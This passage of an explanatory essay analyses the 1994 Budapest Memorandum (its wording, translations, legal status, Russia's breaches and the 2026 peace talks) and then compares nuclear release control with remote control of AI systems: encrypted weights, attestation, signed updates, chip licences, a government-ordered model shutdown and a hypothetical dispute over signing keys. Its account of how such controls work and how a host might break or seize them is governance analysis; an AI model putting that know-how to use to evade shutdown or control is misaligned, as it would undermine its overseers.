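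The fourth paragraph is ambiguous. The words "in which nuclear weapons are used" might apply only to a threat of aggression, in which case the three powers would have to go to the Security Council after any actual attack on Ukraine, nuclear or not. Grant considers this reading possible but doubtful, because the memorandum is mainly about nuclear disarmament. In Völkerrechtsblog's *From Russia Without Law* (2022), the German lawyer Ralf Lewandowski also prefers the narrower reading, in which the words apply to attacks as well. He points out that American and Russian officials have described their assurances to other NPT members in this narrower way. Under either reading, Russia can veto any action the others propose.

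The repeated promises still had some value for Ukraine. According to *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025), they were the first time Russia had recognised Ukraine's 1991 borders, including Crimea, without qualification.

### The other memoranda and statements

Belarus and Kazakhstan signed memoranda in the same form as Ukraine's, with the same three powers and on the same day. The Belarusian memorandum also covers borders and consultation. Russia therefore made similar promises to two allies and to Ukraine, whose leaders feared it.

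France and China, the other two recognised nuclear powers, made separate statements. Euromaidan Press (2014) places both after the memorandum, but Grant, who reproduces the French text in full, dates it to the same day. France said it would respect Ukraine's independence and borders and would seek Security Council help in case of nuclear aggression. It also recalled the principle that states may change borders only peacefully and by agreement. Unlike the memorandum's signatories, France did not promise to consult.

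### Why Ukraine received assurances

Ukraine had wanted much more than the memorandum gave it. One of its draft treaties provided for consultations whose aims were to help Ukraine remove a threat to its security or borders and to impose sanctions on the country responsible. The signatories kept the consultations in the final text but left out both aims.

Ukrainian officials wanted guarantees against Russia in particular. The Russian parliament claimed Sevastopol in 1993, during the negotiations. Soldatenko recalls that the American journalist Strobe Talbott, later deputy secretary of state, wrote in 1992 that no state needed guarantees against Russia more than Ukraine did.

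The United States refused to give Ukraine a **guarantee** because its officials took the term to mean a commitment to use military force, like the one it had given its NATO allies. It instead offered an **assurance**, a political promise to respect and support Ukraine's security. British officials took a similar position. In CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), Pifer, who helped negotiate the memorandum, doubts that the Senate would have approved anything stronger. Soldatenko adds that Washington put cooperation with Moscow first, and that Moscow opposed strong Western commitments to any former Soviet republic.

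The Ukrainians asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its word. Pifer remembers answering, "We're not sending the 82nd Airborne," referring to an American parachute division. The Americans said they would act in some way, but the two sides never discussed how. Pifer gave this account in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026), a Newsweek article based on interviews with people from three of the four countries.

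Pifer attributes the omission to a lack of foresight. He thinks if Ukrainian officials had expected the events of 2014 and 2022, they would have held out for more, and the talks would have reached an impasse. Soldatenko objects that the Ukrainians repeatedly asked for stronger terms because they did fear Russia, and accepted weaker ones because their economy was collapsing and Washington and Moscow were pressing them. The drafts support Soldatenko's claim that the Ukrainians feared Russia, though hardly anyone in 1994 seems to have expected a war on the scale of 2022.

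### Three languages

The memorandum's English title refers to "security assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian titles use *harantii* and *garantii*, which mean "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid. Ukrainian and Russian have separate words for "assurances", *zapevnennya* and *zavereniya*, so those titles could have matched the English one.

Pifer told Averre that early in 1994 he met his Russian and Ukrainian counterparts to settle the meaning of "guarantees", the word their texts use where the English has "assurances". On instructions from Washington, he had both delegations state for the record that they understood the word in the English sense. Sergiy Kyslytsya, a senior Ukrainian diplomat, has said that the memorandum was mistranslated into Ukrainian, according to a headline in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026). If Pifer is right, Ukraine's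 negotiators knew about the difference months before the signing.

The word "guarantees", which is stronger than "assurances", helped Ukraine's government at home, because the Rada had agreed to join the NPT only if the nuclear powers gave guarantees in an "international legal document". The Americans were not always careful about the distinction either. When journalists asked whether the United States now insured Ukraine's borders, Secretary of State Christopher used both "guarantees" and "assurance" in one sentence.

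The versions also differ in less well-known ways. In English, the three powers reaffirm an "obligation" in the paragraph on force and a "commitment" in the other four. The Russian and Ukrainian texts each use one word for both, meaning "obligation". In English and Russian the memorandum becomes "applicable" on signature, while in Ukrainian it "enters into force", a phrase more typical of treaties.

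### Whether the memorandum is legally binding

Russia has argued since 2014 that the memorandum is not an international treaty. Several Western lawyers agree, though not to excuse Russia. Lewandowski bases his view on the drafting history, in which American negotiators chose their words to keep the commitments political. He also notes that two Ukrainian presidents, Petro Poroshenko in 2014 and Volodymyr Zelensky in 2022, called for new, legally binding guarantees, which suggests they did not think Ukraine already had them.

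Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, goes further and argues that the memorandum is only a set of separate promises by three governments, not an agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the sixth paragraph, in which all four states promise to consult. The preamble also connects the promises to Ukraine's disarmament. In March 2014 the American and British governments called the memorandum an "agreement" that contained obligations (*US/UK/Ukraine Press Statement on the Budapest Memorandum Meeting*, 2014).

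The best argument that the memorandum is binding comes from a ruling by the International Court of Justice. In July 1994, five months before the signing, the court ruled in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain that the signed minutes of a meeting bound both countries. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had meant to sign only a political understanding, but the judges gave more weight to the commitments listed in the text. Soldatenko thinks government lawyers should have known about this ruling when they met in Budapest.

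The memorandum contains no statement ruling out a legally binding commitment, although its signatories knew how to write one. At the same summit, participants adopted a code of military conduct and wrote into it that it was "politically binding" and therefore not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. Soldatenko concludes that the four governments deliberately left the memorandum's status ambiguous, so that the Rada could regard it as a legal document and the nuclear powers could later deny that it was one.

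The memorandum contains no duty to defend Ukraine. A binding promise to do so would have changed the military balance in Europe, and as Grant points out, it would have been strange for the United States and Britain to make such a change in so short a text, without ratification at home. This argument is much weaker against a duty to consult.

Belarus registered its memorandum with the UN in 2012. Ukraine registered its own on 2 October 2014, according to the UN record, although Grant believed in March 2015 that no signatory had done so. Registration does not make a document binding, but Soldatenko counts the absence of public objections from Britain and the United States as modest evidence in Ukraine's favour.

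Grant does not reach a firm conclusion on whether the memorandum is legally binding. He finds that the text allows a binding interpretation and that Russia and Ukraine have both referred to obligations under it, while accusing each other of breaking them. The question probably matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests, because the UN Charter already made the invasion illegal. Even a binding memorandum would have added only a duty to consult and, if nuclear weapons were involved, to approach the Security Council. The signatories also did not name a court that could enforce it.

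### The meeting that Russia missed

Russia and Ukraine had used the consultation clause once before, in 2003, to resolve a dispute over Tuzla, a small island off Crimea, with the help of American diplomats. When START expired in December 2009, Russia and the United States confirmed in a joint statement that the 1994 assurances would remain in effect. Even so, the Rada was worried enough in July 2010 to propose developing the memorandum into a treaty.

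Ukraine called for consultations in early March 2014, when Russian troops were already in Crimea. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, invited the other signatories to a meeting in Paris on 5 March. William Hague, the British foreign secretary, and Andriy Deshchytsia, Ukraine's acting foreign minister, attended. Pifer recounts in Brookings' *Honoring neither the letter nor the law* that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris that day but did not attend. Kerry (2014), in *Remarks With British Foreign Secretary William Hague*, regretted that one member was missing and said he hoped to meet that member in the afternoon.

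Ten days later, the Western powers put a draft resolution to the Security Council that declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Grant found no record that any of the governments said it was acting under the memorandum. Russia had already annexed Crimea when the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto, adopted a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity on 27 March.

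### Russia's explanations

Russian officials have defended their conduct in several ways, some of which contradict each other.

Russian officials first said that Russia had not signed the memorandum with the new government in Kyiv, which had taken power in February 2014 after protests drove out President Viktor Yanukovych. Pifer replied that the agreement is between states, and that by Russia's logic countries would have to re-sign all their agreements after every change of government.

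On 19 March the Foreign Ministry accused the United States and the European Union of breaking the memorandum first, by encouraging a coup and so violating Ukraine's sovereignty (Interfax, *West actively encouraged Ukrainian coup, acted in breach of Budapest Memorandum*, 2014). The European Union had not signed the memorandum, and even if the United States had breached it, Russia would still have been bound by its own promise to Ukraine. The ministry also undermined the first defence, because it now treated the memorandum as still in force.

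The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) gave its fullest explanation on 1 April. It said that Ukraine had lost Crimea through "complicated internal processes", citing a 97 per cent vote to join Russia in the 16 March referendum. It said that Russia had never undertaken to force part of Ukraine to stay in the country against its residents' will. The ministry also accused Ukraine of ignoring a commitment to counter aggressive nationalism, contained in a declaration that the four leaders had adopted alongside the memorandum.

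This defence fails mainly because Russian troops were in Crimea before the vote. The Ukrainian government had also not authorised a referendum, and Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use force against them, with no exception for a region that voted to leave.

In January 2016 Lavrov said that the memorandum "contains only one obligation", not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and that Russia had kept it. Russia had not used nuclear weapons, but the memorandum contains other promises, as Pifer pointed out in Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (2016). Lavrov's ministry had acknowledged one of them in 2014, when it said that Russia strictly observed its obligation to respect Ukraine's sovereignty. Lavrov repeated his claim at a later press conference, and VOA's *Russia Violated the 1994 Budapest Memorandum* rated it false.

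Russia has clearly broken the first three of the five promises it repeated in 1994. The third also covers the trade embargoes it has imposed on Ukraine since 2014. The fourth applies only if the wider reading is correct. On the fifth, Lewandowski concluded in April 2022 that Russian leaders had worded their nuclear threats carefully enough to stay within their usual doctrine of deterrence, but Ukraine's Foreign Ministry calls those threats nuclear blackmail.

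### February 2022 and Western aid

Ukraine asked for consultations again in February 2022, shortly before the full-scale invasion, but no meeting took place. The day after the invasion began, the United States proposed a Security Council resolution to halt it, but Russia vetoed the resolution. According to Zelensky, Ukraine's requests after the invasion also went unanswered.

On the text alone, Britain and the United States complied in 2014. They did not attack Ukraine or put economic pressure on it, they attended the one meeting that took place, and they went to the Security Council, even though the narrower reading of the fourth paragraph did not require it. Their record on consultation in 2022 is less clear, because Ukraine asked for consultations and no joint meeting followed, although the signatories had promised to consult whether or not Russia came.

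Many Ukrainians expected more because of what American officials had told them in private. At a 2019 conference organised by the Belfer Center, Pifer and Borys Tarasyuk, a former Ukrainian foreign minister who had also negotiated the memorandum, agreed that its spirit obliged the United States to take a keen interest in Ukraine's security. Both thought Western countries had done too little before and after the seizure of Crimea.

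The response grew much larger after 2022. In the three years to December 2024, the United States gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid. Pifer considers this consistent with what the Americans said in the 1990s, though he thinks they should have given more. Britain and other countries also trained Ukrainian troops and imposed sanctions on Russia. No treaty obliged these governments to help, so they could choose how much to send and when to stop. The aid has kept Ukraine fighting but, as Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025) observes, it has not stopped Russia's aggression.

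### What Ukraine could still withdraw

Ukraine had kept one legal way to respond to a breach. Its accession law treats the use of force by a nuclear state as grounds for leaving the NPT, and Russia's invasion meets this condition. Soldatenko warns that the right to leave might lapse once the fighting has definitely ended, so Ukraine could lose its best legal argument for leaving if it agrees to a ceasefire.

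Ukraine has not used its right to leave the NPT. In October 2024 Zelensky said that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance, then explained that he was arguing for NATO membership and that Kyiv had no plans to build a bomb. Leaving the treaty would also forfeit the memorandum's two nuclear promises, which apply to Ukraine only as a non-nuclear member of the NPT.

Ukraine would then have to build weapons from the beginning. It still cannot enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024), a researcher at the University of Oslo said that the necessary plants would take months or years to build. International inspectors would notice, and Russia would have a strong reason to attack the plants before Ukraine could build a weapon.

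The bargain's main weakness was its timing. Ukraine had to deliver its warheads only once, which it finished doing by June 1996, while the other signatories had to keep their promises indefinitely, under leaders who had not made them. When Russia seized Crimea nearly eighteen years later, all four people who had signed the memorandum were out of office.

Ukraine could stop shipping warheads if the fuel promised in exchange failed to arrive, but security could not be delivered in instalments as fuel could. Once the last warhead had gone, Ukraine had nothing comparable to withhold, and Russia faced no agreed penalty for breaking its commitments. Russia could also veto action by the UN Security Council, the main international body that might have imposed a penalty.

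Stronger wording could have reduced the problem, for example by committing the other signatories to the sanctions in Ukraine's draft. Even then, Ukraine would have depended on foreign governments to carry out their threats many years later. Alliances have the same problem, but their members can make such threats more believable by stationing troops on each other's territory and planning together, neither of which Ukraine got in 1994.

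Some of those involved still defend the memorandum. Kuchma told Averre that it "was not doomed to fail" and that he would not have signed it otherwise. He said he had trusted the Western powers and had not doubted Yeltsin's friendly attitude. Rose Gottemoeller, an American official who had worked on Ukraine's disarmament, argued at the 2019 conference that the memorandum had given Ukraine two decades of peace, but that Ukraine had failed to use them to reform its defence institutions.

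Hoffman argues in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that governments should stop offering security assurances to persuade states to disarm. This recommendation may be too sweeping, because Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted the same bargain and Russia has not invaded either. But both have close ties with Russia, so their experience is weak evidence that the assurances protected them. A state that fears one of the countries offering assurances has good reason to ask for more than Ukraine received.

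### The anniversary and the peace talks of 2026

Budjeryn writes in EPIK's *Promises undelivered* (2026) that few people outside Ukraine noticed the memorandum in 1994, apart from those who had worked on it. In Ukraine it has become a standard argument against accepting vague promises. On its thirtieth anniversary, in 2024, the Foreign Ministry called it "a monument to short-sightedness" and demanded clear, legally binding guarantees. A year later the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Ukraine "no longer trusts empty promises", according to RBC-Ukraine's *'Ukraine no longer trusts empty promises'* (2025).

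The war was still going on at the next anniversary, on 5 December 2026. Clinton wrote on Facebook that the Ukrainians had kept their word and "have every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours". The Ukrainian Foreign Ministry said that Russia had done everything it had promised not to do, and had marked the anniversary by striking Kyiv with ballistic missiles. According to the news agency Ukrinform (2026), the ministry said that a verdict in The Hague would best show that the world had learned the lesson. It also called what Ukraine received in 1994 "political" commitments and *zapevnennya*, the Ukrainian word for assurances.

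The same distinction has come up again in the current peace talks. Jared Kushner, an envoy for President Donald Trump, has said that a settlement could include "Article 5-style security guarantees". Article 5 of the NATO treaty requires members to assist an ally under attack, but each member decides how and need not send troops. A similar promise to Ukraine could therefore leave its partners almost as free to choose their response as they were under the memorandum.

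Kuchma doubts anyone can be certain that Article 5 would work, even within NATO. He wants any new agreement to set out "exactly who does what", and in which circumstances. That would correct the most obvious omission of 1994, when American officials promised to respond but never said how.

Russia's demands make such an agreement difficult. Moscow insists that Ukraine stay out of NATO, rejects any foreign troops in Ukraine, and wants NATO to return its deployments in Eastern Europe to 1997 levels. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who worked on treaties at the Defence Ministry, told Averre that Russia needs assurance against encirclement and attack. Pifer thinks that the two sides could negotiate limits on intermediate-range missiles, but that guarantees to Ukraine would be "meaningless" if they had to satisfy all of Russia's conditions.

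## What the case shows about AI systems run in one place and authorised from another

In 1993 a missile in Ukraine could have Ukrainian guards, paid by Kyiv, and still need release codes from Moscow. Control of an AI system can be split in much the same way, with the machines in one country, under operators who answer to its government, and a company or government elsewhere deciding whether they may run the model. The nuclear case helps distinguish who has the machines, who can make them work and who has the right to decide. It is less useful for predicting how a dispute over an AI system would unfold, because people rely on AI systems for daily services, which missiles do not provide.

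### How an AI system can depend on a remote party

A trained AI model consists mainly of its **weights**, which are billions of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. To keep control of a model, a company has to control the weights, the machines that run them, or both.

AI companies usually provide their models as a remote service. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, so a country that depends on the service does not have custody of the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of leading American models never leave US territory, so foreign users get "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

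Some companies also let customers run a private model on their own premises. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers Google's Gemini models this way, either connected to the internet or completely cut off from it. The supplier then needs some other way to stop the customer from copying the weights. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has published a design that uses encryption:

1. The supplier delivers the weights in encrypted form.
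2. The customer's machine produces signed evidence of what it is and what software it is running, a step called **attestation**.
3. A key-release service checks this evidence.
4. If the evidence is satisfactory, the service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
5. The model runs on the customer's premises, and the supplier sees neither the requests nor the answers.

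If a foreign supplier runs the key-release service, it can withhold the key the next time the machine requests it. A machine that already has the key would probably keep running until it restarted, unless its designers had set it to request the key more often.

Suppliers also control updates. They sign each one digitally with a secret **signing key**, and the machine rejects any update without a valid signature. This is routine throughout the computer industry.

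Chips can already prove their identity to a remote service. NVIDIA does not use this ability to sell licences to run its chips, but its free Fleet Intelligence service checks once a day, or on demand, that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips have genuine, unaltered firmware. Customers choose whether to install the service, and it cannot change how a chip works. When NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, the company said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

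Mandatory location checks for AI chips are still a proposal. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to reveal whether anyone has smuggled exported chips to places such as China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that a House committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and signals that show roughly where a chip is. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

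Foster had earlier wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. That would come closest to a Soviet blocking device, but is the least developed of these ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and places off-switches and chip-enforced licences among those that still need research.

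| Mechanism | What the remote party can withhold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service | All access to the model | In general use |
| Signed updates | New features and security fixes | In general use |
| Encrypted weights on the customer's machines | The key that unlocks the model | Available from suppliers |
| Attestation | Approval of the machine, on which a key may depend | In use, often optional |
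| Location checks | Nothing directly, but they can expose a smuggled chip | Before Congress |
| Chip licences and off-switches | Use of the chip itself | In research |

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a remote service from users worldwide. Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

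Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

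The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

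Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the controls and told Anthropic in a letter that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to test future models.

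The government could not turn the models off itself. It sent a letter, and Anthropic's staff turned them off while the company publicly objected. Rozenshtein, an American law professor, called the result a "global kill switch". In the terms used for the Soviet system, the government had the authorising control and the company had the enabling one, much as the president gave permission and the General Staff held the codes. The order worked within hours because Anthropic was subject to American law and chose to comply.

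Users lost the service long before anyone could settle whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal basis but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questioned the order because it covered the models themselves without identifying any controlled information they might produce.

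Access for users outside the United States depended on a dispute between an American company and its government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the episode as part of a shift in which decisions about access to such AI models move out of open politics.

### Matching the parts

Most parts of the nuclear arrangement have a counterpart in an AI system, though some of the pairings are looser than others.

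| Nuclear weapons in Ukraine | AI system in a host country | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Data centre | A data centre needs constant power and cooling |
| Warhead | Model weights | Weights are easy to copy |
| Missile crews and guards | Operators and security staff | Operators keep a daily service running |
| Release codes | Decryption and signing keys | A machine may need keys again and again |
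| General Staff | Supplier that holds the keys | The supplier is usually a private company |
| President's permission | Government licence or order | A government may order a service to stop, not start |
| Lines that carry launch orders | Network that carries requests, keys and updates | Cutting the network can protect a local copy from its supplier |
| Warhead servicing | Updates and repairs | An outdated model does not become radioactive |

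The operators and guards of a data centre are a close match for the missile troops. A host government could pay them, appoint their managers and win their loyalty, as Kyiv did with the troops in 1992 and 1993. Staff loyal to the host could refuse to send the machines abroad or to erase what was on them. But they could not produce a missing key, just as missile officers did not gain the release codes by taking the Ukrainian oath.

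This limits what a country gains by moving an AI system onto its own territory. Several large companies now sell "sovereign" AI, which is supposed to give governments more control over the machines and data they use. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. A government that runs the data centre but needs authorisation from abroad to use the system has something close to the administrative control Ukraine had over the weapons.

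Updating a model corresponds only loosely to servicing a warhead. Ageing warheads became dangerous to handle, whereas a model that receives no updates keeps working. However, its software gradually accumulates known security flaws, and better models overtake it. The host is therefore under pressure to reach an agreement with the supplier, but has no fixed deadline because the weights do not expire.

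The comparison is weakest on communications. Moscow needed working lines to launch a missile, so it built several backup channels. An AI supplier needs a connection to stop a system, whether by withdrawing a key or sending a shutdown command, and the host may be able to cut it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a possible US government programme, recommends isolating the data centres from outside networks for security. This would rule out a remote shutdown device, so the president would have to order a halt through a designated member of staff. Isolation would give more power to the people in the building, unless the machines also needed licences that expired.

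### Where the comparison breaks down

Ukraine could use its locked warheads to put pressure on Russia and the United States for years without disrupting any services at home. A locked AI system puts pressure on the host instead, even though the host has the machines, because hospitals, banks and tax offices that use it have to find a substitute on the first day.

The host also has less to bargain with than Ukraine had, because weights are easy to copy. Russia had to bring each warhead home on railways that ran through Ukraine. A supplier has its own copy of the weights and can abandon an encrypted one abroad. The host could use the machines, its payments or its electricity as leverage, but probably not the copy of the model.

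A host that has the weights in readable form can copy them. Russia could count warheads as they arrived, but nobody can prove by counting that a host has deleted every copy of a file, even if it returns one. Inspectors would have to rely on records, supervision of the machines, or trust.

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has no central lock on the model. It can stop offering updates but cannot recall the copies. There is no Soviet equivalent, since the General Staff never gave out working warheads with their codes. A country that relies on a downloadable model is safe from the kind of withdrawal that happened in June 2026, though a chip that needed a licence could still stop it from running the model. If the weights are locked but the chips are not, the host can load a different, perhaps weaker, model onto the same chips and restore part of the service.

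The speed of withdrawal is another large difference. Anthropic shut off two models within hours and restored the general one 19 days after the order. The strategic warheads took about 27 months to leave Ukraine by train, which gave the governments time to adjust payments and settle disputes between shipments. A government that can withdraw a service within hours can act before it has checked its facts, but it can also reverse the decision almost as quickly. Russia could not have returned the warheads to Ukraine in three weeks.

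A data centre is also far easier to stop than a missile force. Ukraine never got a button to block launches, but a data centre stops if its operators turn off the power. The host therefore has negative control over its own machines without the supplier's help, though not over the same model running elsewhere.

A determined host might try to break the locks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences added to existing chips through firmware as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help if the host admitted inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the security problems of chip-based checks are severe and unsolved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design for future hardware, with a tamper-proof enclosure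 around the chip and a separate processor that enforces agreed rules.

The definition of a successful takeover matters here, as it did in the estimates of how long Ukraine needed to take over its missiles. A host that unlocked one model would still need replacement chips, security fixes and eventually a newer model, and it might have to get them from the countries it had just antagonised.

### A region secedes

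Suppose a federation uses one AI model for hospital records, taxes and benefit payments. The data centre is in the northern region, where electricity is cheap. An agency in the capital holds one secret key to unlock the weights whenever the machines restart and another to sign updates. The northern region then declares independence.

Users notice nothing on the first day, because the machines are running and already have the decrypted weights. The northern government has physical custody once the operators and guards answer to it. It can switch the model off, but it needs the capital's key to restart it after a power cut. The capital can refuse the key but cannot make the machines run if the north has shut them down, so neither government has full operational control.

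Both governments then claim the signing key. The capital says it is the federation's only continuation. The north answers that the key belonged to the whole federation and that northern taxpayers helped pay for it, so the north should have a share. The machines have no way to judge this argument, which is close to the one Ukraine made about Soviet property.

While they argue, the capital sends an update that would let it shut the model down remotely. The machines check the signature and find it valid, which shows only that the signer had the secret key and that nobody has altered the update since it was signed. The machines cannot tell who ordered the signature, whether that person still had the right to order it, or whether the north agreed. The Soviet command system had the same limitation when Gorbachev passed his codes to Yeltsin.

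The north asks for a system in which both governments must sign each update. Engineers could build this easily, but the machines will accept the change only if the capital signs it with the existing key. The north therefore needs the capital's cooperation, much as Ukraine needed Russia's for its blocking button.

Then an engineer from the agency moves north with a copy of the signing key. Each government can now send valid updates that contradict the other's, and the machines may install whichever has the higher version number. If the north acts first, it can replace the capital's key with its own on the machines' list of trusted keys. It would then control updates, but would have no better claim to that control than it had the day before. An agreement, a court or recognition by other governments might give it a better claim, but that would not change how the machines behave.

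### Joint consent, a local stop or a transfer

The two governments in this example could share control, let the north keep only the power to stop the machines, or negotiate a handover.

Requiring joint consent would have more force than the veto that the CIS agreements promised Ukraine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses chips that need the approval of several parties, an arrangement it calls "akin to distributing a veto". If the machines required both governments' signatures, either government could block their use by withholding its own. It would not have to obstruct them physically, as Ukraine might have done by parking a truck on a silo.

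A veto that suits a weapon may be a bad way to run a service. If two governments must both agree to fire a missile, a disagreement usually means that nobody fires it, which most people would welcome. But if a hospital's AI system needs both governments' consent to run, either one can cut off access to the hospital's records by doing nothing. The governments could reduce this danger by requiring joint consent only for changes to the model and otherwise letting it run as it is. They would then need a quicker way than a joint update to stop the model if someone discovered a dangerous flaw.

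They could also let an outside party see what the AI chips are doing without letting it block them, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests could be done through chip licences. A similar arrangement would have answered Ukraine's complaint about the tactical warheads in 1992, but it would not satisfy a government that feared a shutdown or a harmful update.

A local power to stop the system is simpler, because the north already has it. The operators can cut the electricity if the capital sends an update they consider dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar within a single project, where even junior technical staff could halt the training of a model, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. But the north would interrupt its own services each time it did this, so threats to do it over minor disagreements would not be very credible. The capital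 could also run another copy of the model elsewhere.

A negotiated transfer is the clearest way to end the dispute. In Ukraine, the warheads went to the government that held the codes, but here the easiest transfer is probably in the opposite direction. The capital could give the north the key, or the north could keep the machines and switch to another model while the capital continued to provide the old one. Sending the machines to the capital would be slower and would leave the north without the computing power it needs.

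The order of payment would matter as much as it did in 1994. Ukraine handed over its warheads in instalments, but the capital could not hand over a permanent key that way. Once the north had the key, the capital could not take it back if the north stopped paying, and would be relying on promises, as Ukraine was after its last warheads left. Short licences would spread the risk. The capital could renew the north's right to run the model each month in return for a monthly payment, and release the permanent key with the final payment. To protect the north, each licence would have to last long enough for it to switch to a substitute if the capital did not renew.
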